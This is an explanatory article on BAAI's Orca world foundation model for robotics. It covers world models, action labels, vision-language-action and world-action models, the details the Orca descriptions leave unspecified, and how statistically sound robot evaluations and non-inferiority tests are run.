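# Orca, BAAI's world model trained without action labels

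## World models, action labels and how robots are usually trained

Orca is a world foundation model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, released in July 2026. Most robot training relies on action labels, which are records of commands. According to descriptions of Orca, its base model learns to predict the next state of a scene without these labels and matches specialised systems across five robotics tasks. If that holds up, it matters because action labels are much scarcer than video.

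A world model predicts how an environment changes over time. A world foundation model is a world model trained on broad data and meant to be adapted to many tasks, like a large language model. World models appeal to roboticists because a robot with a good one can compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them.

The state is the model's description of a scene at one moment. Its contents depend on the task. For a robot that clears a table, *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) includes the robot, the dishes, the rag and the table in the relevant world. The state is either the camera image itself, which is a grid of pixel values, or a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Engineers call these numbers learned features and the list a latent state.

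Strict definitions of a world model include actions. Write $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action at that time. Leaving aside a term for reward, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the model as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts and the hat marks a prediction. They require that the model respond to particular actions, that it run for many steps on its own predictions, and that somebody use those predictions to make decisions. A network that merely continues videos fails the first requirement, since nothing fills the place of $a_t$. For a similar reason Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, class video generators as visual planners and not as explicit models of dynamics. Much current usage is looser. A model trained without action labels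 either counts as a world model only in the looser sense or has to find some substitute for $a_t$ in the video.

Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, with a controller paired with a second network that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018. Their system compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 32 numbers, learned how those numbers evolved, and trained an agent inside the resulting simulation before transferring it back to the original task. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a form of world simulation, and Google DeepMind's Genie learned controllable virtual environments from unlabelled internet video. Nvidia's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2 then applied large-scale video training to robotics.

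### Predicting pixels and predicting features

Next-state prediction means training a model to predict the next state from the present and past ones. It needs no human annotation, because the next frame of the video shows the right answer.

In the first form the state is the image. Writing $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$, and leaving out the action where the video carries none, the model learns a distribution over the next frame:

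$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t}).$$

Predicting pixels keeps everything the camera recorded, including much that a robot has no use for. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and most of them may describe wood grain and shadow. If training penalises every pixel equally, a tabletop that fills half the frame outweighs the cup standing on it. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that an image model can reproduce irrelevant detail and miss features that the task depends on. Pixel-wise training can also produce blurry predictions when more than one outcome is possible. If a cup might either slide or tip over, a model that must predict a single image does best by averaging the two outcomes. Generators that sample one possible future at a time avoid the blur but need more computation.

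People can at least judge predicted frames by eye, but *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that physical understanding is poor across the leading video generators and does not correlate with how realistic their output looks.

The second form predicts features. In the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, an encoder turns the present frame into a list of numbers $z_t$, and a predictor estimates the list for the next frame:

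$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{predictor}_\theta(z_t), \qquad z^{\text{target}}_{t+1} = \mathrm{enc}_{\bar\theta}(o_{t+1}).$$

The bar on $\bar\theta$ marks a slowly updated average of the encoder's weights. Training reduces the distance between the two lists, and no part of the system redraws the image. Latent world models generally compress the state heavily. Zidan and colleagues give 32 to 256 numbers as typical, while even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels takes 12,288.

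Ideally the encoder drops texture and lighting and keeps position, speed and contact, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it loses the position of the cup, even accurate predictions are useless to a robot. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder maps different images to the same list, so prediction is trivial and the features contain no information. These faults are also harder to see without a decoder to turn features back into pictures.

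### What an action label costs

An action label is a record of the command in force at a given moment in a video, such as a joint movement or the closing of a gripper, or a key press in a video game. Video without these labels is called action-free. For the DROID dataset, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) recorded people steering a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, through everyday tasks in homes, offices and laboratories. Three stereo cameras filmed each attempt, two on tripods and one on the wrist. The computer also stored the command 15 times a second, both as joint values and as a pose for the hand, along with the gripper setting. An average demonstration lasts about 17 seconds, so it has roughly 250 labels.

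A person had to produce each of those commands. The DROID operators held the controllers of a virtual-reality headset and moved the arm by moving their own hands, a method called teleoperation. Before starting in a new place, they had to wheel in the robot, position the cameras and use a checkerboard to measure where each camera stood relative to the arm. This calibration makes it possible to match the commands, which use the robot's coordinates, to the images, which use the camera's. One scene typically yielded no more than 20 minutes of data. Fifty people using 18 robots at 13 institutions took 12 months to collect 350 hours, an average of seven hours each. That total excludes about 16,000 failed attempts.

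The calibration can still be wrong. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) overlays the robot's computed outline on DROID images and shows errors in some of the recorded camera positions. The comparison covers 20 scenes and promotes an automatic alternative, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate for the whole dataset.

Companies have collected more robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists about 10,000 hours for one commercial model, π0, and about 20,000 for another, LingBot-VLA. Meta, by contrast, pretrained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video. Action labels are also specific to a robot's body. Seven joint values for a Franka arm can't tell a two-armed robot on wheels how to move, but a video of a cup sliding across a table shows the same event whatever pushed it.

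### Forward and inverse dynamics

A forward dynamics model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. An inverse dynamics model infers the action from the states before and after it:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{a}_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Take an arm pushing a cup along a straight line. The gripper stands at position $x$, the cup at $c$ to its right, and the action $a$ is a command to move the gripper $a$ centimetres to the right. Treat both as points, and suppose the cup stops when the gripper does. Then

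$$x' = x + a, \qquad c' = \max(c,\; x + a).$$

These two equations are the forward model. With the gripper at 0, the cup at 2 and a command of 5, the gripper moves to 5 and takes the cup with it. The inverse model computes the command from the two frames: $a = x' - x = 5$.

That was easy because the camera showed the gripper. Suppose it shows only the cup. If the cup stays at 2, every command from 0 to 2 fits equally well. If a person slides the cup to 5 while the arm stands still, an inverse model that relies on the cup's position will infer a push that never happened. Changes that the agent's actions did not cause are called exogenous, and they are common in ordinary video.

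Training $f$ or $g$ in the usual way takes examples that contain both states and the action between them, hence action labels. Latent actions are an attempt to do without. A latent action is a short code $u_t$, inferred from two successive frames, that is meant to stand for the action between them. Lu and colleagues write the scheme as

$$u_t \sim q_\phi(u_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = F_\theta(z_t, u_t).$$

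One network compresses the change between the frames into the code, and a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code must be short, or the first network could copy the whole later frame into it. For the cup, a single number might come to represent the length of the push, but not in centimetres or joint angles. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that LAPA and Genie, two systems that learn latent actions from video without action labels, still require a separate mapping to each robot's actions.

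### Vision-language-action models

One common kind of robot model is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers take a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot commands. Google DeepMind introduced the term with RT-2 in 2023.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a prominent example from the company Physical Intelligence. VLA training of this kind maximises the probability of the commands that human demonstrators gave:

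$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell) \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is the camera images and the robot's joint positions, $\ell$ is the language instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is a chunk of successive commands. The action labels are the training target, and the formula contains no future camera images.

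π0.5 was trained in two stages. For 280,000 steps the model learned to predict text, object locations and commands, with the commands rewritten as discrete symbols so that one network could treat them like words. It then trained for another 80,000 steps together with a smaller network, the action expert, which learned to remove random noise mixed into demonstrated commands. When controlling a robot, the model first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it. Each command consists of 18 or 19 numbers that control two arms, their grippers, a torso lift and a wheeled base, and the robot receives 50 commands a second.

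About 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. In the first stage, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, but these included recordings of other robots, which also carry action labels. When Black and colleagues removed the other robots' data, the robot did significantly worse at household tasks in mock homes. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to those tasks, though it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object. Labelled movement therefore mattered more than web knowledge for the household tasks. But the web data consisted of material such as image captions and questions about pictures, so the experiment does not show what large amounts of action-free video would have added.

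The robots also worked in three real homes that were not in the training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in a sink. The scores there measure progress, so putting half the dishes in the sink counts as about 50 percent. This is more lenient than a success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task. Physical Intelligence has since published newer versions. One of them, π0.7, from April 2026, uses a small world model to generate pictures of its next subgoal.

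### World-action models

The other common kind is the world-action model (WAM), which learns to predict both future observations and actions. Most current WAMs start from a video generator. According to Kadam and Parsa, a video model has learned how scenes change but is weaker at language and reasoning, while a VLA follows instructions well but models physical dynamics less well.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing the actions. A joint model learns a single distribution over frames and commands,

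$$p(o_{t:t+H},\, a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{<t}, \ell),$$

while a plan-then-act model splits the job in two:

$$p_{\text{plan}}(\hat{o}_{t:t+H} \mid o_{<t}, \ell)\;\cdot\; p_{\text{idm}}(a_{t:t+H} \mid \hat{o}_{t:t+H},\, o_{<t}).$$

When asked to move the cup, the plan-then-act model first generates a video clip of the arm pushing it across the table. An inverse dynamics model, the second factor, then works out the commands that would produce the motion in the clip, and only this factor needs action labels.

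Zhang and colleagues divide the field more finely, into four designs that differ in what the video component passes to the rest of the system and where action labels are used.

| Design and example | What video prediction contributes | Where training uses action labels | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine, then execute (UniPi) | Predicted frames | In the separate inverse dynamics model | Errors in the frames carry over into the actions |
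| Feature-conditioned (Video Prediction Policy) | Internal features of the video model, without finished frames | In the action module | Hard to inspect what the features convey |
| Joint (Cosmos Policy) | Frames and actions from one network | In adapting the network to output actions | Video and action objectives may pull apart |
| Auxiliary (Unified Video Action model) | An extra training signal, which developers can drop in operation | In training the controller | No explicit predicted future to act on |

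*Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes a shift towards joint designs, because in a two-part system the video generator gets no training feedback from the quality of the actions. Some joint models can still learn from unlabelled clips because they apply separate noise levels to video and actions, which lets the same network train where the actions are missing. GR-2, a joint model from 2024, was pretrained on 38 million web video clips and then trained to predict video and actions together on about 40,000 robot trajectories. Only the second, much smaller stage included commands for the robot it had to control.

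## What BAAI released and how Orca is trained

The claims about Orca come from brief descriptions, not from BAAI's paper, model page or announcement. The descriptions include the release month and headline claims, but not the architecture, training objective or data. BAAI's documents may well include these details, so their absence below doesn't suggest that BAAI has withheld them. The missing details limit what we can conclude from "next state" and "without action labels", since each phrase could describe several quite different designs.

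### The institute

BAAI, also called the Zhiyuan Institute, was founded in November 2018. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government established it, with backing from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Beijing Daily instead names the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District as the founders. DigiChina also reports that BAAI receives government funding and data.

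By 2021 BAAI had a research team of more than 260, including 94 part-time scholars, and aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade. Its best-known early model, WuDao, had more than a trillion parameters. BAAI's ethics centre published the Beijing AI Principles in 2019. In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing where scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on AI systems that can replicate themselves autonomously or deceive their creators (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024).

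In March 2025 the US government added BAAI to its Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and a second Chinese organisation of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but names no model or chip. Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by US export rules, including some goods made abroad, and officials refuse licences by default. The rule limits the hardware BAAI can buy but doesn't prohibit others from using its models.

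Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that BAAI called the listing a mistake and described itself as "non-governmental" and non-profit. "Non-governmental" is hard to reconcile with BAAI's founding, unless it refers only to legal form. BAAI also told Chen that it had open-sourced around 200 models, with nearly 600 million downloads. An open release of Orca would fit that record, but it is unclear from the descriptions whether BAAI has published the weights or code, or under what licence.

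### What the "next state" could be

The descriptions of Orca do not specify whether it predicts the next state as an image or as a list of learned features, or whether it predicts a fraction of a second ahead or several seconds. They also do not specify whether it takes an action as input, infers a latent action from the video, or continues the scene without either.

BAAI has used the phrase before, in *Emu3.5* (2025), which presents the earlier model of that name as a world model that "natively predicts the next state" across vision and language. The phrase can leave much of a model's design unspecified, and Orca may work quite differently, so Emu3.5 is not evidence of Orca's design.

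Emu3.5 represents both words and images as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A separate network, the tokenizer, divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and assigns each patch one of 131,072 visual tokens. An image of 512 by 512 pixels thus becomes 1,024 tokens. The main network, with 34.1 billion parameters, reads text and image tokens in a single sequence and learns to predict each token from those before it:

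$$\max_\theta \; \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, which can represent text or part of an image. The "next state" is in practice the next stretch of this sequence, and a decoder turns the image tokens back into a picture. The formula has no separate variable for actions, but if the training sequence contains a sentence about what someone is doing, the model can use it like any other text.

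The time between frames matters as much as their format. Most of Emu3.5's training data came from about 63 million internet videos, which averaged six and a half minutes each and totaled nearly seven million hours. BAAI used software to cut each video into scenes, then trained on one frame from the middle of each short scene and frames taken at regular intervals from longer ones. This averaged 0.27 frames per second, or about one every 3.7 seconds.

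At that spacing, a cup may be at one end of the table in one frame and at the other end in the next, with the whole push missing. π0.5, which issues 50 commands a second, would issue about 185 in that gap. A model can learn from such frames that people move cups and where the cups tend to end up, but it gets much less information about when the gripper touches the cup or how fast it pushes. If Orca's states are that far apart, its base model is closer to a planner than to a controller, whereas with states a tenth of a second apart it could learn the details of contact. We can't tell which is the case without knowing the interval between one state and the next.

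### What "without action labels" could cover

The claim concerns Orca's base model, and developers often train a base model in several stages. Emu3.5, for example, had two stages of pretraining, then fine-tuning on chosen examples, then reinforcement learning, in which a reward score guides further training. The descriptions of Orca do not specify which stages "base" includes. Read literally, the claim rules out recorded commands in all of those stages but allows three other sources of information about actions.

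"Trained without action labels" could describe a base model trained on robot video with the commands deleted or one trained only on video of people. If BAAI took recordings like those in DROID and discarded the joint and gripper commands, the base model would have no action labels, but it would have trained on video of robot arms doing household tasks, perhaps the same arms it later had to control. The data wouldn't be cheap either, since it would still come from teleoperation. A base model trained only on video of people would be more impressive, since it would have to apply what it learned from hands to grippers.

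Language also provides information about actions. Emu3.5's training videos came with speech-recognition transcripts that timestamped each word. If a narrator in a cooking video tells viewers to push the cup to the left, the words identify one of the many movements that might happen next. They aren't action labels, because they don't specify joint angles, but they help distinguish what the person meant to do from whatever else changed in the picture, which silent video doesn't do.

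Written annotations can even show a model where a gripper should close, without containing any robot commands. The *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier BAAI model for robots whose training data included 561,000 question-and-answer pairs about what objects are for and how to use their parts. In one pair, the question is which part of a handbag a person can grasp to carry it, and the answer marks the handle in the image. BAAI generated the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and took the locations from existing annotations of object parts. If Orca's training included similar material, it would be accurate to say that Orca learned "without action labels" but not "from video alone".

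The third source is an estimate of the action. Software can track a person's hand through a video and calculate its path, which is close to the path a gripper would have to follow. Latent actions are a less explicit version of the same idea. Neither requires recorded commands, but training on tracked hands would still give a model much of the information that action labels contain.

### From the base model to robot commands

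Something has to convert Orca's predictions into commands before a robot can attempt a task. The descriptions do not cover how BAAI did this. It could have used a new module that learns from labelled demonstrations on each robot, a separate inverse dynamics model, or a conventional controller that steers the gripper towards positions supplied by Orca. The first two normally need action labels, so the finished robot system may depend on them even though the base model does not.

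RoboBrain 2.0 shows why the division of labour between model and controller matters. The model, whose larger version has a 32-billion-parameter language model, outputs text or coordinates, such as a point to grasp or a path across the image. According to the *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report*, downstream controllers execute those coordinates. If such a system drops a cup, the model may have chosen a bad point or the controller may have missed a good one, and a success rate doesn't separate the two. Orca's results on the five robotics tasks have the same problem if a separate controller moved the robot.

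It also matters which weights BAAI froze, or left unchanged, during adaptation. If BAAI froze the whole base model and trained only a small action module on 50 demonstrations of a task, good performance would suggest that the base model's features already contained most of what the task needed. If BAAI instead retrained every weight on thousands of demonstrations, the performance might come mostly from the labelled data. To isolate the effect of Orca's pretraining, a test would need to adapt a second network of the same size, without that pretraining, on the same demonstrations. Any difference in performance would then come from the pretraining.

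### Other missing facts

The descriptions also lack several facts that a technical paper or model page would normally include:

- **Model sizes and speed.** A large model may take too long over each prediction to correct a movement while the robot is making it.
- **Inputs.** The base model may see one camera or several, and it may or may not receive instructions in words or the robot's joint positions.
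- **Amount and sources of data.** Without the number of hours, and the shares that come from robots, people and simulation, nobody can compare Orca's use of data with that of other models.
- **BAAI's reasons for the design.** Avoiding the cost of action labels is an obvious motive, but the descriptions do not attribute it to BAAI.
- **Ablations and scaling results.** An ablation removes one part of a system and measures the loss. Here the most useful one would replace next-state prediction with another objective on the same video. A scaling result would show whether more video without labels keeps improving robot performance.
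- **Results outside robotics.** Tests of physical prediction or video understanding would help to show whether Orca is a general world model or mainly a good starting point for robot controllers.

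## Orca's results on five robotics tasks

Orca reportedly matches specialised systems on five robotics tasks, but the descriptions of this result don't include the names of the tasks or systems, or any success rates. It is also unclear who ran the tests and whether they used real robots or a simulator.

To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how the testers defined success on each task, which robot or simulator they used, and which systems they compared with Orca. The reader would also need each system's number of trials, successes and labelled training demonstrations. The number of demonstrations matters even for Orca, because whatever component turned its predictions into motor commands may have learned from action labels. Tests of other robot models show how much these details can change a result.

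### Which specialists, and how many demonstrations

A specialised system might be a network trained from scratch on one task, or a large pretrained model fine-tuned for it. The second kind is usually harder to match. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared the two on two-armed robots at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). The team pretrained a large model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. For each test task, they fine-tuned a copy of it on that task's demonstrations and trained a network of the same design from scratch on the same data. On average the fine-tuned copies did better, both in simulation and on real robots. Without fine-tuning, the large model did no better on average than the networks trained from scratch, and on real robots in ordinary conditions it did worse.

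Matching the other models would be a modest result if BAAI fine-tuned Orca for each task and the others were trained from scratch. It would be more impressive if a single Orca model matched fine-tuned models on all five tasks.

A tie also means little unless both models were trained on the same demonstrations. When TRI's robots set a breakfast table, the fine-tuned model completed more of the steps with 15 percent of the demonstrations than the network trained from scratch did with all of them. A similar result for Orca would be better evidence for its pretraining than a tie on equal data, because the main appeal of pretraining a base model without action labels is that it might need fewer of them later. But TRI pretrained its large model with action labels throughout, so that model's success does not show that pretraining without them works as well.

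The number of demonstrations can decide which system wins, so a developer who reports results for only one number could show a win, a draw or a loss. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several controllers to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. With 12 demonstrations, a fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 trials, while ACT, a smaller network trained from scratch, succeeded in only one. With 100, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 and π0.5 in about 70 percent. At some number in between, the two would have looked evenly matched. The study covers one task and one arm, and Cowling fixed the length of training, so longer training might have helped π0.5.

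A rival model's strength also depends on how it was set up, and a badly set up specialist would be easy to match. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 in two ways. Training the whole action expert, the part of the model that produces movements, led to 130 successes in 200 trials. Low-rank adaptation, which trained only 0.07 percent of the model's weights, led to 4 successes in 110. Another controller, Diffusion Policy, hardly ever started moving until Cowling cut the idle seconds from the beginning of each demonstration.

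### Running a fair trial

Robot controllers are sensitive to small changes in their surroundings. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports that a shirt-folding controller succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from those arrangements. If BAAI ran its own tests of Orca but took the other models' scores from earlier papers, differences between laboratories could easily affect the scores more than differences between models.

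Success also needs to be defined before the trials begin. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate while putting the cup down, and tip it over. Two of them judged the trial a failure, and the third judged it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend writing down the criteria and using evaluators who didn't train the controllers and don't know which one is running.

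The TRI LBM Team followed this advice. For each starting arrangement, its evaluators ran every controller in random order without knowing which was which. They reset the objects between runs by matching the live camera view to a stored picture. Other staff then rechecked about 27 percent of the real runs and disagreed with the original evaluator about whether the run had succeeded in 2.3 percent of them. That level of evaluator error is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in most robot tests.

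Choosing which version of a model to report can introduce a larger error. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports results for the best of three checkpoints in each condition and acknowledges that this biases the success rates upwards. If three checkpoints each have a true success rate of 60 percent, the best of their three scores over 20 trials will average about 69 percent. A comparison would be unfair if Orca's score were the best of three checkpoints and its rivals' scores each came from one.

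### From a tie to a match

Suppose, as an invented example, that Orca succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and a specialist in 12 of 20. Orca leads by 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance alone tends to move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} = 0.15.$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 29 points, either way, so Orca could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points behind to 39 points ahead. The trials therefore do not establish that Orca is better, or even as good.

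Suppose Orca succeeds in 9 of 20 trials and the specialist in 14. Orca is 25 percentage points behind, but with so few trials the confidence interval runs from 55 points behind to 5 ahead. Because the interval includes zero, a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if Orca were much worse than the specialist.

Twenty trials per task is nonetheless common. *SHAPE* (2026), a November study of robot hands, uses that number. Cowling measured the noise directly by testing each checkpoint twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10.

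TRI's results show the same problem when the differences are real. On five long tasks that were new to the large model, its fine-tuned copies were clearly better than networks trained from scratch when results were pooled across tasks. But when each task was considered separately, 50 trials per system were enough to separate the success rates on only two tasks, and the other three could be mistaken for ties.

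Medical researchers have a standard way to support a claim that one treatment is about as good as another. In a non-inferiority trial, they choose in advance the largest deficit they would accept, called the margin, and assume that the new treatment is at least that much worse. They claim non-inferiority only if the results are hard to reconcile with that assumption. Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, give formulas for the number of patients required, which work equally well for robot trials. If both systems have the same true success rate $p$ and the margin is $m$, each needs about

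$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2}{m^2}$$

trials. The values $z_{0.95} = 1.645$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution. They set a 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting a system that falls short by the full margin, and an 80 percent chance of accepting one that is truly equal. For a success rate of 65 percent and a margin of 10 points, the answer is about 281 trials per system. The same formula gives the deficit that a smaller test could usually rule out:

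| Trials per system | Deficit that the test has an 80% chance of ruling out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 38 points |
| 50 | 24 points |
| 100 | 17 points |
| 200 | 12 points |
| 281 | 10 points |
| 1,125 | 5 points |

These figures assume that the two systems are equally good and that both succeed 65 percent of the time. If both succeeded 95 percent of the time, showing a match within 10 points would take only about 59 trials per system. Even so, a test with 20 trials per system has little chance of showing a match within any margin a user would care about.

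*Superiority and non-inferiority*, a medical article, argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice. A 10-point deficit might be tolerable for a robot that sorts laundry but not for one that carries glasses. A wider margin can also be acceptable if the new method has other advantages. Marley-Zagar and colleagues describe a tuberculosis trial that accepted a 10-point margin because the new treatment was much shorter. If Orca needed far fewer labelled demonstrations, BAAI could make a similar case, but it would have to choose the margin before seeing the scores.

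Robotics researchers have occasionally run such a test. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) compares controllers trained on 150 human demonstrations with controllers trained on 1,000 computer-generated ones, using a margin of 5 points in either direction. The success rates looked similar, but the test did not show equivalence on any of the four tasks for either type of controller. Across all four tasks combined, the data ruled out a large difference in only one direction. The study therefore describes the performance as similar but not provably equivalent.

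Orca's claim covers five tasks, so it also matters whether "matches" refers to the average or to every task. If each task had a success rate near 65 percent, about 56 trials per system on each task would be enough to rule out a 10-point deficit in the average. TRI's 50 trials per task would come close to that number. But two systems can have the same average even if one leads by 10 points on four tasks and trails by 40 on the fifth.

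Supporting a claim about every task takes far more data. If Orca were truly equal to its rival, 281 trials per system on each task would give it an 80 percent chance of passing any one test, but only about a 33 percent chance of passing all five, assuming the results were independent. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80 percent would take roughly 510 trials per system on each task, or about 5,100 robot runs for Orca and one rival, compared with 1,800 real runs in TRI's whole study.

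### Getting by with fewer trials

Evaluators can save effort by stopping once the answer is clear, but they can't repeat an ordinary significance test after every trial, because each repetition raises the risk of declaring a false winner. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced a method called STEP, designed to limit this risk. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable total risk of declaring a false winner. With a maximum of 50 trials and a total risk of 5 percent, STEP allows an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk with each trial.

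Before the robot moves, a computer goes through every score the two systems could have after each trial and decides which are lopsided enough to stop and declare a winner, and which require another trial. It makes the set of stopping scores as large as it can while keeping the risk within the allowance, even in the worst case, where the two systems are equally good. The evaluator then only has to look up the current score.

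STEP saves many trials when one system is much better than the other. In a towel-folding test, one checkpoint succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials and a later one in 92 percent. STEP would have identified the better checkpoint after 19 trials of each. But when Snyder and colleagues compared two open robot models, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate, the result was still undecided after 100 trials each, with success rates of 68 and 76 percent. They calculate that if those were the true rates, a confident decision would require a limit of about 500 trials.

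Two equally good systems are therefore the worst case for STEP. It will usually run to the limit and stop without a winner, and Snyder and colleagues warn against treating that outcome as proof that the systems are equal.

STEP also accepts only success or failure, which discards information about how far the robot got. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, a controller flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but served it in only 4. A robot that never moved would have had only a slightly lower success rate. Graded scores give credit for each completed step, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

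The successor to STEP, N-SCORE, can use such scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running total of the evidence, $X$, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they update it by

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr),$$

where $r_1$ is the new system's score, $r_0$ is the old system's, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one result counts. If the new system is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who accepts a 5 percent risk can therefore check after every trial and stop when $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, a clear win multiplies $X$ by 1.5 and a clear loss halves it, so eight straight wins would be enough. In practice N-SCORE adjusts $\xi$ as results come in.

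Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and N-SCORE to TRI's five long tasks. A full test took 500 real runs. STEP needed 376 using only success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 286 using graded scores. On the apple-slicing task, STEP found no winner after 50 trials per system, but N-SCORE found one after 29. Neither method found a winner at installing a bicycle brake rotor.

The same arithmetic can also test whether a new system matches an old one. Adding the margin $m$ to each difference gives $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0 + m)$, so $X$ tends to grow unless the new system is worse by at least $m$. With a margin of 10 points and $\xi$ at 0.5, each tied trial multiplies $X$ by 1.05, and 62 straight ties would bring it to 20, enough to establish the match. Real trials are noisier. If two systems each succeed 65 percent of the time, independently of one another, $X$ would need about 270 trials per system to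 reach 20, even with a well-chosen $\xi$. A fixed-length test needs 281, so stopping early saves few trials when testing for a match.

Graded scores can help more because, as *SHAPE* points out, scores between 0 and 1 never vary more than pass-or-fail results with the same average, and usually vary less. At a 65 percent success rate, pass-or-fail results have a standard deviation of 0.48. If the standard deviation of graded scores were 0.3, the fixed-length test would need about 111 trials per system instead of 281. But the margin would then be a difference in progress through the task, and two systems can make equal progress while one finishes far more often. Any graded scores for Orca would therefore need to appear beside success rates.

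Comparing Orca with several rivals also raises the risk of declaring a false winner. Orca and five specialists would form 15 pairs, and if each pair carried a 5 percent risk, the risk of at least one error would be much higher. The usual remedy divides the 5 percent among the pairs, so every comparison needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each settled pair's share of the 5 percent to the unsettled pairs and directs new trials to where they are most useful. It leaves systems tied if the data cannot separate them. In the best case in its tests, this method needed roughly half as many trials as the usual remedy, but on synthetic data for five controllers it needed 1,102 instead of 1,170.

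Such ties are common even in large tests. When Badithela and colleagues analysed 5,106 runs of seven controllers from RoboArena, a shared robot test, the top five remained tied at 90 percent confidence, although their average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. RoboArena's leaderboard method put all seven in a definite order. Neither a place next to another system in that kind of ranking nor a tie in AnyRank would show that Orca matched that system. A tie means only that there is not yet enough evidence to rank one above the other.

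## Theory: what watching without action labels can teach

Theory can help judge Orca even without detailed scores, because it shows what any model could learn about control from video alone and what it couldn't learn from any amount of video.

A model might be trained on clips of hands approaching a door, which opens in 60 percent of them. People may push the door 60 percent of the time, and it opens only when they do. Or the door may be automatic, with a poor sensor that responds to 60 percent of hands. If the picture is too coarse to show contact, both explanations fit the clips equally well. But a robot has to push the manual door, while it only has to wait for the automatic one.

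Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives a similar example of a television that changes channel, either because a viewer has a remote control or because the set is broken. The general form is

$$p(o' \mid o) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi(a \mid o),$$

where $o$ is the present frame, $o'$ is the next one and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is how often people choose action $a$. Video shows only the left-hand side. The right-hand side has two unknowns, what each action does and how often people take it, and many combinations of the two give the same total. Schur proves that video of a single pattern of behaviour can't settle the matter in general.

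Knowing who is in each clip helps. Suppose the door opens for Ann 90 percent of the time and for Ben 30 percent. If it's the same door and it works the same way for both, the gap must come from what they do. Schur proves that with enough people whose habits differ enough, a model can recover the effect of each action. The model then lacks only the names of the actions, which a few labelled examples supply.

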